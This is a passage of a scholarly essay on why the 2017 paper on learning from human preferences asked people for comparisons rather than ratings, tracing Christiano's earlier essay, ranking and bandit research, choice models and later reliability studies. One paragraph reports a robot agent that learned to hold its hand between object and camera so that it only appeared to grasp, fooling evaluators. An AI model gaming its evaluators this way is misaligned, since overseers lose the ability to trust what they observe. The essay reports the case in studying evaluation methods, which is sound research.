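In *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons*, Christiano then considers the objection that the problem disappears if one person makes both estimates. He replies that when he estimates the same thing several times without remembering his earlier answers, he tends to get different results. He strongly suspects that this is true of everyone, but says he hasn't "seen research on that question". This shows that by April 2013 he had reached an important part of the case against ratings through his own experience.

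A reader then told him about some evidence. The comment under the essay describes a 2008 study by Vul and Pashler, who asked people a trivia question and repeated it to the same people two weeks later. Averaging one person's two answers improved accuracy by a third as much as averaging the answers of two different people. The commenter explains this by dividing a person's random error into a stable part, with variance $s^2$, and a part that changes from one occasion to the next, with variance $w^2$. Averaging two answers from the same person reduces the expected squared error by $w^2/2$. Averaging answers from two people reduces it by $(s^2+w^2)/2$. If the first reduction is a third of the second, then

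$$\frac{w^2}{s^2+w^2}=\frac{1}{3},$$

so about a third of the random variation comes from people changing their own answers.

Christiano replied to other comments in the same discussion, so he probably read this one. If he did, he knew of at least one published study that measured inconsistency in numerical judgments four years before the 2017 paper. He couldn't have learned from it that comparisons are more consistent, because the study, as the comment describes it, didn't include any. He had also published his argument for using comparisons before the comment appeared, so the study may have made him more confident in his view but can't have been its source.

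### Whether introspection can carry other people's findings

When Christiano says that comparing feels easier, he may be repeating something he had heard. The 2013 remark shows only that he hadn't seen research on whether one person's estimates vary. He could still have heard that people prefer comparing to rating, either by then or in the several years before the experiments.

The claim that comparing is easier was also circulating outside academic papers. *Pairwise comparisons for relevance evaluation*, an undated blog post about judging search results, discusses a paper that makes this claim. The writer isn't sure that it is true, and prefers absolute judgments because they are much easier to compute with. A researcher could therefore have come across the idea in a blog, though in this case as a claim that was still open to doubt.

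In the 2013 essay, Christiano builds the case for comparisons step by step from an example about carbon emissions, which makes unconscious borrowing less likely. Someone repeating a familiar fact about raters would not have needed to work through such an example. In the essay on ratings, he then applies much the same reasoning to a person supervising an AI system. It is therefore more likely that Christiano worked out his own reason for using comparisons than that he borrowed it, though he may have come across supporting evidence along the way.

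### From one author's idea to the team's choice

The 2017 paper had six authors at two organisations, and one of the six wrote the essay. Any of the other five could have proposed comparisons for a different reason, such as familiarity with Akrour's papers. Christiano is listed first, which makes it more likely that his ideas shaped the design but doesn't show who suggested comparisons.

The announcements that accompanied the paper do little to settle this. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), published on June 12, opens with the need to develop AI responsibly. The next day, Dario Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray presented the work in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) as a way to avoid writing goal functions by hand. They describe the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify", which is the feasibility reason. They also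 spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip, and found the result much less elegant than the one a person had taught in under an hour. That comparison favours human feedback over a hand-written reward, but the post never discusses asking people for ratings.

OpenAI's post shows that the team watched how people judged and changed the task when the evaluators had trouble. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it. The team added thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. A team this attentive to its evaluators could easily have noticed that they had trouble giving scores, so the paper's claim to have "found" this is believable even without published data.

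An account of Christiano's research from nine months earlier is evidence that he had not yet settled on comparisons. In it, Kumar gives the example of a phone that interrupts a call with a calendar alert. An evaluator judges whether that one decision was desirable, without comparing it with another. The article was for general readers, so Christiano may have kept the example simple. But if the essay dates from early 2016, he was still using single judgments to explain human feedback after arguing for comparisons.

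The same article contains another idea that appears in the 2017 design. Christiano told Kumar that researchers should ask for feedback on the decisions where it "would most reduce our uncertainty". The 2017 team credited Christian Daniel's group for its version of this rule, but Christiano had a similar idea before the paper. The citation therefore doesn't show whether the team learned the rule from that group or later recognised it in the group's work.

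Most likely, Christiano expected comparisons to work better, and the team tried both kinds of question informally and got the result he expected. This would explain why the essay describes how rating feels, while the paper reports a finding. It would also weaken the finding as evidence about people. If the labellers in those trials included Christiano, who had already written that rating feels hard, he would have expected to find scoring difficult and would have had little reason to look for a better rating scale.

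## Whether judgment research arrived indirectly, through ranking methods and design tools

Research on human judgment could also have influenced Christiano and colleagues indirectly, through a method that others had built on it. To trace that influence, a reader has to check whether each group took a formula, an algorithm, a precedent or a finding about people from the group before it. Formulas and algorithms are easy to reuse without the findings that inspired them.

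Research on human judgment could have reached the 2017 paper indirectly, through work on ranking software, search engines that learn from their users, design tools for artists, or mathematical models of choice. The work on design tools matters most, because one such paper that Christiano and colleagues cite argues against rating scales and refers to research on decision-making in support.

### Clicks and ranking software

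Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell University, trained search engines on the links people click. In a 2002 paper, he treated a click as a comparison between results rather than a vote for a page. People usually read results from the top and click the most promising link they have seen so far, so they may click a poor page only because the pages above it looked worse. If somebody skips the first two results and clicks the third, Joachims infers that the third looked better than both. He infers nothing about the fourth, which the person may not have looked at, or about whether the third was any good.

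In 2005, Thorsten Joachims and his co-authors tested what clicks reveal about the quality of search results by tracking searchers' eye movements and having judges assess the same results. Searchers clicked the top links more often than the quality of those links justified, even when the experimenters had secretly rearranged them. Counting clicks was therefore a poor way to score a page, but comparisons inferred from clicks matched the judges' comparisons reasonably well. In 2008, Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Joachims reported a test on a working search engine for scientific papers. None of the eight absolute measures they tried, such as the number of clicks, reliably showed which of two ranking methods was better. They could tell which was better when they mixed the results of both methods into one list and counted whose links attracted more clicks.

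These results favour relative measures over absolute ones, but they are only loosely related to the claim that people compare more consistently than they score. Nobody asked the searchers to rate or compare anything. The absolute measures failed because a click depends on what else is on the screen. That doesn't show that the searchers would have given inconsistent scores if asked.

Akrour and colleagues took up ranking methods in 2011. They describe their robot-training method as inspired partly by learning-to-rank, the branch of machine learning that trains search engines to order results, and they fitted their scoring function with SVMrank, a program that Joachims wrote. The program solves this problem:

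$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i>j}\xi_{ij}
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\langle w,\mu_i\rangle-\langle w,\mu_j\rangle \ge 1-\xi_{ij},\quad \xi_{ij}\ge 0.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the summary of run $i$, $w$ is the list of weights, and $i>j$ means that the expert ranked run $i$ above run $j$. The preferred run should score at least one point higher than the other, and $\xi_{ij}$ is any shortfall. $C$ sets how heavily shortfalls count.

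In the earlier example, run A spent 70% of its time near a wall and run B, which the expert preferred, spent 20%. Weights of −1 for the wall and +1 for the open put B one point ahead, so there is no shortfall and the total is ½(1 + 1), or 1. Weights of −0.5 and +0.5 put B only half a point ahead. With $C=1$, the value that Akrour's group used, the total is then ½(0.25 + 0.25) + 0.5, or 0.75. The program selects the smaller weights despite the shortfall because their total is lower.

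Joachims's problem uses the same mathematics, but a description of how well a web page matches a query replaces the summary of a run, and clicks supply the pairs for each query. Nothing in the mathematics depends on how people behave. The pairs could come from clicks, an expert's direct choices, or ratings. SVMrank accepts a number for each item and forms the pairs itself, so it could use star ratings unchanged.

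The references in the 2011 paper fit this reading. Akrour and colleagues cite two papers by Joachims. They cite one, on training a program to do well on a chosen performance measure, as an example of learning-to-rank, and the other, on making that training faster, for the software and the formulation. Neither is one of his studies of searchers. They took only an algorithm from him, so by 2011 the evidence about people was no longer being passed on by this route.

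The 2017 team didn't keep the SVMrank algorithm either. SVMrank assigns zero loss to a pair once the preferred item leads by one point. Under the Bradley–Terry formula that the team used, a two-point lead still gives a loss of 0.13, so training continues to widen the gap. The 2017 paper cites nothing by Joachims.

### Search engines that learn from their users

Joachims's name appears again in a 2014 poster on programming by feedback. In it, Akrour and colleagues list earlier systems in which a person and a computer take turns, and cite "Joachims et al., 2012" for information retrieval. *Learning with the human in the loop* (Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer, 2015) gives the reference as Shivaswamy and Joachims. Sebag's slides for a French audience, *Programmation* (2015), use both versions in similar lists. The poster therefore almost certainly refers to a 2012 paper on coactive learning by Pannaga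 Shivaswamy and Joachims.

In coactive learning, the computer proposes an answer and the user improves it a little. A search engine might show a list of results, and the user might move one of them up. The user doesn't need to produce the best list, only a better one. Sebag and colleagues give the update rule as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t,\bar y_t) - \phi(x_t,y_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the query, $y_t$ is the computer's list, $\bar y_t$ is the user's improved list, and $\phi$ turns a list into numbers that describe it. Suppose the two numbers measure how near the top the recent pages and the official pages are. The computer's list has values (0.3, 0.9), the user's has (0.8, 0.6), and the current weights are (0.5, 1). The computer's list scores 1.05 and the user's scores 1.00, which explains why the computer chose its own. The update adds the difference between the lists, (0.5, −0.3), and the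 weights become (1.0, 0.7). The user's list now scores 1.22 and the computer's 0.93.

Each correction contains a comparison, since it shows that the user prefers the second list to the first. The user also does more work than the 2017 contractors did, because the user has to make one of the two options.

Ashesh Jain, Brian Wojcik, Joachims and Ashutosh Saxena brought this kind of feedback to robot arms in 2013. According to Akrour and colleagues, users of Jain's system could either re-rank the robot's suggested movements or correct one directly. Akrour and colleagues considered this an advantage because a user who supplies new movements can rescue a system that has settled on a mediocre solution and stopped exploring. Jain's paper, which has "trajectory preferences" in its title, appeared at the same conference as the 2017 paper, four years earlier. Christiano and colleagues cite sixteen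 works on learning from human feedback, but not Jain's. The omission suggests that they didn't get their design from this branch of the literature, though they may have known the general idea and overlooked the paper.

*Programming by Feedback*, which the 2017 team did credit, links more directly to evidence about searchers. In it, Akrour and colleagues describe a 2009 paper by Yisong Yue and Joachims that introduced the dueling bandits problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, a gambler chooses among several machines, sees how much each one pays, and tries to lose as little as possible while finding the best. In the dueling version, the gambler plays two machines at a time and learns only which did better. Yue and Joachims needed this version because when two rankings are mixed together, clicks can show which is better but not how good either one is.

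Their method starts with a ranking rule that has weights $w$ and tries a slightly altered rule,

$$w' = w + \delta u,$$

where $u$ is a random direction and $\delta$ is a small step. If the altered rule attracts more clicks, the search engine moves its weights some distance in the direction $u$. Otherwise it keeps them and tries another direction. Over many searches the weights drift towards rules that win. Akrour and colleagues point out that the feedback in this scheme comes from a whole population of users, whereas a robot's trainer is usually one person.

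Yue and Joachims justified their use of comparisons with earlier studies of clicks, including the 2008 test of absolute measures. *Programming by Feedback*, a paper by Akrour and colleagues that the 2017 team said it followed, cites the same test, so its reference list includes evidence for relative over absolute measurement. But the sentence containing the citation mentions the test only as the source of the procedure for mixing two rankings, which Yue and Joachims used to collect comparisons. It omits the failure of the absolute measures, so readers would have to open another paper to learn why Yue and Joachims used comparisons.

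In their work on dueling bandits, Yue and Joachims assumed that each ranking has a hidden quality, which rules out circular preferences. Later researchers dropped the assumption, and in 2015 Miroslav Dudík and his co-authors defined the best choice when preferences can be circular as a "von Neumann winner", a random mixture of options that beats or ties with every single option on average. The minimax solution in Christiano's essay is the same as a von Neumann winner.

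The 2015 paper may have come out before Christiano wrote his essay, so he could have known of it, but nothing in the essay indicates that he did. He doesn't use the name, and his problem is different, since he wants to train one system against itself while bandit researchers want to limit losses during learning. If he borrowed from the paper, he took a way of handling circular preferences. His reason for distrusting ratings appears earlier in his argument and doesn't depend on that method.

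Sebag's slides show that her group knew some psychology by 2015. Sebag and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* for the claim that people are often inconsistent and construct their preferences on the spot. They use this claim to explain why the computer needs a model of the user's mistakes, so they treat it as a warning about comparisons. They also cite a 1987 study by George Furnas and his co-authors, which found that people use very different words for the same thing. They conclude from it that judging whether a document is relevant is easier than writing the query that would find it. This is a version of the feasibility reason, backed by published evidence about people. It supports showing people finished results to rate or compare.

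### Design tools and the case against rating scales

The 2017 paper cites four works on using human preferences outside reinforcement learning. Three concern interactive evolution, in which software produces variants of a design, a person judges them, and the software breeds new variants from those the person liked. Machwe and Parmee (2006), in *Introducing Machine Learning Within an Interactive Evolutionary Design Environment*, describe such a system for designing bridges. It combines engineering criteria and aesthetic rules with the designer's sense of what looks good. They added machine learning to reduce the mental load of assessing one solution after another. That would be a reason to ask the designer fewer questions, whether they ask for ratings or comparisons.

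Two earlier systems are precedents for letting people steer a program by choosing. On Picbreeder, which Jimmy Secretan and his co-authors described in 2008, visitors choose the pictures they like from a set and the site breeds the next set from them. Sørensen, Olsen and Risi did the same in 2016 with controllers for Super Mario Bros. Casual players repeatedly picked the behaviours they preferred, so nobody had to write a rule for scoring them. The reason for using choices is again feasibility, and the task resembles those in the Atari experiments of the following year.

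The fourth work is the only one known to justify its questions with research on how people judge. *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design* (Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas, 2010) describes a tool for animating smoke. The animation system had 12 settings that interacted in ways even its developers found hard to predict. The tool shows an artist several animations, records which ones they prefer, and uses the answers to choose new settings.

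Brochu and colleagues explain why the artist doesn't rate the animations. Different people use a numerical scale differently, one person's use of it drifts over time, and the first examples a person sees influence later scores too much. For these effects they cite a 1993 work that their reference code identifies as the book by John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson on how people make decisions. They add that asking people to choose between two examples can reduce some of these problems, citing a 2001 work by the economist Daniel McFadden.

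Brochu and colleagues, whose paper the 2017 team cites, give the same consistency reason, with published support. The wording is also similar. Brochu and colleagues write that it is generally impossible to sample a person's valuation directly and "get a consistent response from users", and the 2017 team writes that it is difficult to get "consistent absolute scores".

The argument had appeared in two related publications. *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007) presented an earlier tool that helped artists choose the look of a material, such as how shiny or metallic it is. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) presented the same tool with a fuller discussion of human judgment. The table lists the sources each publication cites for its statements about people.

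| Statement about people | Brochu and colleagues, 2007 | Brochu and colleagues, 2010 | *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's rating scale drifts | Siegel and Castellan, 1988 | Payne and co-authors, 1993 | Both of these |
| Early examples dominate later ratings | Not mentioned | Payne and co-authors, 1993 | Siegel and Castellan; Payne and co-authors |
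| People are very good at comparing | Kingsley, 2006 | Not mentioned | Kingsley, 2006 |
| Choices give steadier answers than ratings, or avoid some of their problems | Kendall, 1975 | McFadden, 2001 | Kendall, 1975 |
| People judge differences better than absolute amounts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Kahneman and Tversky, 1979 and 1992 |

These citations support the argument less than their number suggests. Siegel and Castellan's *Nonparametric Statistics for the Behavioral Sciences* and Kendall's *Rank Correlation Methods* are statistics handbooks, which researchers consult for ways to analyse rankings. Kingsley's work, from an economics department, is more relevant because it concerns paired-comparison experiments, but its title doesn't mention ratings. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. It helps explain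 why a rating might shift when the reference point does, but it doesn't test whether people compare more reliably than they rate. None of the publications cites the experiments on web pages or translations, which had measured both kinds of judgment and would have supported the argument better.

The design tools provided no test of comparisons against ratings. In a study for the 2007 paper, Brochu and colleagues had five people search for a target image among 38 materials by repeatedly choosing which of two images was more like the target. Over 50 trials with each method, people needed an average of 8.6 clicks when the software picked images likely to improve on the best so far, and about 18 when it picked images at random or the ones it was least sure about. The result concerns which pairs to show, because nobody gave a rating.

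Brochu and colleagues also became more cautious about comparisons. In 2007 they had promised "far more robust results" for less mental effort. In 2010 they wrote that choosing between two examples has its own drawbacks, and that users had found it inefficient to see only two at a time. Their new tool therefore showed four animations together. Picking the best of four implies three comparisons, since the user prefers the chosen animation to each of the others.

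The 2017 team could have learned the argument against ratings directly from the animation paper, or through Akrour's group, which knew Brochu's work well. But Akrour's group didn't pass the argument on in its 2011 or 2014 paper. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues cited the 2007 paper only for its way of choosing what to show next, and explained that they couldn't use it. In 2014, they named Brochu's group as the first, to their knowledge, to have studied this kind of interaction, but explained the user's role by saying that no computable function describes a satisfactory image. They used a paper that argued from the unreliability of ratings as an example of the feasibility reason, and didn't mention drifting scales.

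The direct path is shorter. Christiano and colleagues cite the animation paper, but not where they explain why they avoided scores. A team member who read as far as the paper's account of its method would have seen the argument about ratings, but someone looking for related work might have read only the abstract, which mentions showing examples and asking for feedback but doesn't discuss ratings. Authors often collect such references when they write up finished experiments, so the team could also have found the paper too late for it to affect the design.

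Given this citation, we can't safely assume that the published evidence was in fields too distant for the team to notice. At least one author probably had a document at hand that contained the team's main argument and a reference for it. But if that author had learned the argument there, citing the paper a second time would have taken only a few characters. The omission suggests either that nobody connected the paper to the remark about scores or that nobody thought the remark needed support.

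### Models of choice as a common ancestor

The last indirect route is the formulas that turn hidden scores into choice probabilities, which came from the study of human choice. Brochu and colleagues trace their formula to "A law of comparative judgement", which the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927, and to a 1951 article by Frederick Mosteller.

Thurstone supposed that an item doesn't produce exactly the same impression every time. In the version that Brochu's group uses, an item with true value $f$ produces an impression $f+e$, where $e$ is a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The person chooses whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the errors are normally distributed and independent, the probability of choosing item 1 over item 2 is

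$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f_1-f_2}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If item 1 is better by 1 and $\sigma$ is also 1, the person chooses it 76% of the time.

Bradley and Terry's 1952 model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one, which gives similar results and is easier to calculate. Their article concerns experiments in which each judge sees only some of the items. Luce reached the same formula from a general rule about choosing from a set. He gave each option a positive strength $v$ and made the probability of choosing it proportional to that strength:

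$$P(i) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}.$$

If two options have strengths of 3 and 1, a person chooses the first 75% of the time. Adding a third option with a strength of 2 lowers this to 50%, but the first is still chosen three times as often as the second. Setting $v_i=e^{R_i}$ for two clips gives the formula in the 2017 paper. Shepard's 1957 article was about how people generalise from one stimulus to another, which it connected to the distance between the stimuli in "psychological space".

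By the time of the 2017 paper, researchers in both crowdsourcing and reinforcement learning were using these models. Brochu and colleagues note that they could have used Bradley and Terry's version instead of Thurstone's. They also mention Arpad Elo's chess ratings, and the 2017 team cited the same book for those ratings ten years later. Shared references are weak evidence that one group learned from another, because each could have taken the models from a textbook.

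Citing one of the models also doesn't show that comparing is better than rating, because a choice model fits good and bad judges equally well. If $\sigma$ is 10 instead of 1 in the example above, the model still holds, but the person picks the better item only 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. To find out whether ratings would be worse, a researcher would need to know how noisy they are, and the model has no term for rating noise.

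Thurstone's model in this form even implies that comparisons have no advantage. Suppose people who are asked for ratings simply report their impressions, $f_1+e_1$ and $f_2+e_2$. Ordering the two ratings would then give the right answer 76% of the time, the same as asking for a choice. The ratings would also contain more information, because they would show how far apart the impressions were.

Comparisons gain an advantage only if ratings contain an additional error, such as the drift that Brochu's group describes. Suppose that a rater's standard moves from day to day, adding an error with standard deviation $\tau$ to every rating given on the same day. If the rater scores the two items on different days, the probability of getting them in the right order is

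$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{f_1-f_2}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2+2\tau^2}}\right).$$

With $\sigma=1$, $\tau=2$ and a true difference of 1, this is 62%. If the person scores both items on the same day or compares them side by side, the extra error cancels and the figure stays at 76%.

The case for comparisons therefore depends on the size of $\tau$, or of some other error that affects ratings but not choices. Only experiments such as those by Shah and colleagues can show how large that error is.

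## Whether later papers added the missing evidence

In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues remarked that people compare more consistently than they score, but they gave no data, which left an obvious gap for later users of the method to fill. Within a year, one group tested the claim and found less support for comparisons than the remark suggested. Other researchers mostly explained their labels without asking how well people judge, and some later described the advantage of comparing as an established fact.

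### Two early successors

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), which came out three months after the 2017 preprint, kept using ratings. Its system is a neural-network version of TAMER. A person watches an agent play the Atari game Bowling and rates its behavior as it plays. The software applies each rating to the agent's actions from between 4 and 0.2 seconds earlier, and the network learns to predict the rating that each action would get. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. After 15 minutes of feedback, agents often played better than the people who had trained them.

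Warnell and colleagues recommend live scores for tasks that people find difficult or impossible to demonstrate. The same feasibility reason was given for comparisons, which confirms that it doesn't favour either kind of label. They also list two differences from the 2017 paper's method. Theirs needs no simulator running in the background while the person gives feedback, and it learns from a few thousand steps of play instead of about 10 million. Neither difference concerns human judgment. If people could not score consistently, this group had more reason than most to care, but its comparison of the two methods doesn't mention the problem.

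Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, kept comparisons. Three of the six authors, Jan Leike, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, had also co-written the 2017 paper. The group calls that paper its direct predecessor and cites it for the method they use to learn from preferences. Their introduction defends comparisons only against demonstrations, on the grounds that a demonstrator has to know how to play the game, while someone who gives feedback only has to judge the outcome. The same is true of someone who scores clips, so this argument doesn't favor comparisons over scores.

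Ibarz and colleagues do name a drawback of comparisons, that a person supplies only a few hundred bits of information per hour. The arithmetic is roughly right. A choice between two equally likely answers carries one bit, and a contractor who takes three to five seconds per pair can make 720 to 1,200 choices in an hour without a break. A score out of ten could carry up to 3.3 bits, though errors in the score would reduce that. The low rate was therefore a natural reason to reconsider ratings, but they added demonstrations instead, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

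### A test with translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, studied the question directly with human raters. They wanted to use reinforcement learning to improve a translation program. In an earlier attempt, users of an online store had given translated product titles 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale, but the program had learned nothing useful from them, and the researchers suspected that the ratings were unreliable. They also noted that no existing work on learning from human feedback, including the 2017 paper, had systematically investigated how reliable the feedback was.

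The researchers used two programs to translate German sentences from TED talks into English. They chose 400 pairs whose translations were similar in length but differed as much as possible on an automatic measure of quality. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). Fourteen other students saw the translations in pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". All of them were fluent in both languages. The researchers repeated a quarter of the pairs to check whether people gave the same answers both times.

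They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement in the data, $D_o$, with the disagreement that chance would produce, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The table lists the main results.

| | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after adjusting for each person's use of the scale | 0.28 | No adjustment available |
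| Agreement of people with themselves, on average | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between the most self-consistent people | 0.51 (8 people) | 0.39 (5 people) |
| Agreement between people, leaving out the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| How easy people found the task, from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy) | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Strength of the correlation between the reward model's scores and translation quality | 0.22 | 0.13 |
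| Quality of the final program's translations (27.0 before training) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

People making comparisons agreed with each other no better than people giving ratings. Raters agreed better than people making comparisons once the researchers adjusted for generous and strict raters, by subtracting each person's average score and dividing by that person's standard deviation. Suppose a generous rater averages 4, a strict one averages 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A 5 from the first and a 3 from the second both become +1, so the two raters now agree. The adjustment can't correct for someone whose standard shifts from one day to the next, and it had no effect on how well people agreed with themselves.

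Comparisons scored higher on self-agreement, at 0.51 against 0.40, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 30 people, the test was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% range of roughly −0.04 to 0.26 for the difference, so the data are consistent with anything from no advantage to a large one.

The 0.51 figure for agreement between raters needs more caution than the others. Kreutzer and colleagues got it after dropping everyone whose repeated ratings were too inconsistent, which left half of the raters. For comparisons they set a stricter cut-off and kept 5 people out of 14. Agreement changes with the cut-off, and few people remained in either group. When they dropped disputed translations instead of unreliable people, agreement was slightly higher for comparisons than for ratings.

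Students found comparing a little easier than rating. The evidence is ratings on a ten-point scale from two different groups of people, which is the kind of evidence that critics of ratings distrust. The students' explanations are more informative. Raters struggled to weigh one type of error against another, and to score a long sentence with a few serious mistakes. Students who compared had trouble when both translations were similar or similarly bad. In his essay on comparisons, Christiano expected them to be most useful when all the outputs were bad. Akrour's group warned of the opposite, and these students' difficulties fit that warning better.

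Kreutzer's team picked pairs that differed in quality, at least by the automatic measure, which should have made choosing easier than it would be for random pairs. But they calculated alpha differently for the two tasks, which makes the results hard to interpret. For ratings, a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, while for comparisons, only the order counts. Carterette and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of web pages by turning each assessor's labels into choices and counting agreement on those. Kreutzer's team had ratings for both translations in every pair and could have done the same.

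### Why the ratings trained a better model

The second half of the study bears on the argument that a model learns more easily from comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model to predict the adjusted ratings and another to predict the choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula as the 2017 paper had. They checked how well each model's scores tracked the number of edits needed to turn a translation into a reference version. The model trained on ratings did better, with a correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.13 for the model trained on choices.

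The gap was just as large when a program supplied the labels, so human inconsistency is probably not the main explanation. Models trained on simulated ratings reached 0.26, and models trained on simulated comparisons reached 0.13. A likelier explanation is that each pair contained two translations of the same sentence. Suppose a person rates two translations of one sentence 2 and 1, and two translations of another sentence 5 and 4. The ratings show that the second pair is far better than the first, but the comparisons show only which translation won in each pair. Learning the overall level of quality helps a model on a test that ranks translations of many different sentences, and only the ratings supply that level.

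The advantage of ratings shrank during reinforcement learning, when the program mainly has to learn which translation of a given sentence is better. Training with the ratings-based model raised the program's BLEU score, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a reference, by 1.1 points over the starting program, while training with the comparison-based model raised it by 0.8. The researchers averaged three training runs for each model and describe the difference as significant, but they did not have people judge the final translations.

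The reward models also learned only partly from people's answers. Because 800 translations are so few, the researchers added 90,000 others with automatic scores and drew about four in five training batches from these. The experiment therefore shows that a small number of human ratings can be useful, but it is a weak test of how a reward model would behave with almost nothing but human labels, as in the 2017 experiments.

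Whether the study supports the 2017 claim depends on what the team meant by "consistent". If it meant that different people agree, the study found no advantage for comparisons. If it meant that one person gives the same answer twice, the difference was in the predicted direction but could be due to chance. If it meant that scores for different clips fit a single scale, which is how Christiano's essay uses the word, the study shows that people did use the scale differently and that a simple adjustment corrected part of the problem. These results don't contradict what the 2017 team observed, because scoring a written sentence is a different task from scoring a two-second clip of a simulated robot, but they do show that the claim was uncertain enough to need testing in each new setting.

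### How other researchers used the result

Six months later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out a research programme based on the 2017 method. Three of its six authors had worked on the 2017 paper. Unlike that paper, it cites research about people to support its claim that they generally do badly when they train an agent by giving it numerical rewards. The sources are a 2008 paper by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal and a 2017 paper by James MacGlashan and his co-authors.

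According to Leike and colleagues, people make two mistakes when they give rewards. They often reward progress towards the goal as well as the goal itself, so an agent maximizing those rewards might step forward, back and forward again to be rewarded twice. They also change their rewards according to how well the agent is already doing. A later survey describes MacGlashan's version, in which a trainer rewards a small improvement generously at first and stops rewarding the same action once it becomes routine. Christiano had described nearly the same difficulty in his essay, based on imagining himself as the rater.

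Among the later papers, the one by Leike and colleagues is the first to support an argument against scores with published work on how people behave. That evidence covers only half of what the 2017 claim requires. Leike and colleagues describe the cited work as concerning people who reward an agent directly, and it doesn't show that the same people would do better at comparing. They call it an open question which kind of feedback works best for which task.

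Kreutzer's study had recently addressed that question for translation. Leike and colleagues cite it in a list of prototypes that learn from different kinds of feedback, next to the 2017 paper, as an example of learning from "trajectory preferences". The list omits that half of the study was about ratings and that ratings produced its best result, which was evidence against comparisons.

They give much fuller support for the feasibility reason. They base their whole programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They compare this to a well-known computer science problem, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a route can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed one is quick. The analogy makes the assumption more plausible for difficult tasks,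 but it gives no reason to prefer either comparisons or ratings.

Kreutzer and Riezler, who co-wrote the translation study, returned to the subject more critically in 2020. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) complain that discussions of which feedback is best contain "a lot of blanket statements" about the advantages of pairwise comparisons. They write that the 2017 paper and two projects that applied comparison labels to language models, one by Daniel Ziegler and his co-authors in 2019 and one on summaries by Nisan Stiennon and his co-authors in 2020, all promoted learning from preferences without evaluating how reliable the preferences were.

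The complaint is weak evidence about the two language-model projects. It doesn't include the reasons Ziegler's or Stiennon's team gave for choosing comparisons, or what either cited in support. It also comes from researchers with a rival result to defend, and it is careless in places. For example, it lists the 2017 paper, which was about robots and games, as work on summarisation. The complaint is better evidence that, three years after that paper, specialists still regarded the advantage of comparisons as something people asserted.

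In 2020, some of the researchers who ran the 2018 study summarized its mixed result as a clear one. The original paper had called the reliability of the two kinds of label comparable. The 2020 summary says that agreement "proved to be higher" for ratings, and gives figures of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, calculated after dropping the less consistent participants. It mentions this filtering a few sentences later, but not that agreement without it was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. It also says that the common assumption that comparing is easier "turned out to be false" for translation, although the students in the study had found comparing slightly easier.

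The 2018 and 2020 papers also cite a doubtful source for the common assumption that comparing is easier. Both attribute it to Louis Thurstone's 1927 article, but Thurstone's model of choice, in the form that Brochu's group used, gives comparisons no advantage over ratings. Thurstone may have made the remark somewhere in the article. But the citation credits the idea to the founder of a method without giving any measurement of ease, a habit that the critics of comparisons shared with other researchers.

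### From "posited" to "firm psychological basis"

Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, review five ways people can guide a learning agent. They write that some researchers "have posited" that asking for preferences is more natural when the agent's situation is too complicated for detailed scoring, but they don't name those researchers or any study that tested the claim. They later add that watching two clips and choosing between them might take more time or mental effort than giving a score.

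In the same survey, Zhang and colleagues also call ratings an attractive form of guidance because people can give them relatively easily. Two of the four authors, Garrett Warnell and Peter Stone, had worked on *Deep TAMER*, so they had experience with ratings and perhaps some loyalty to them. The survey is still a useful corrective because it shows that researchers could describe both comparisons and ratings as easy when they didn't have to choose between them.

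It also reports what researchers had learned about people who give scores. Robert Loftin and his co-authors found that some trainers mostly reward good actions and ignore bad ones, while others mostly punish bad actions and ignore good ones. Thomas Cederborg and his co-authors found that the instructions trainers receive can change what they mean by staying silent. Ratings look unreliable partly because researchers had studied how people give them. In its case for preferences, the survey cites no comparable study of how people make comparisons.

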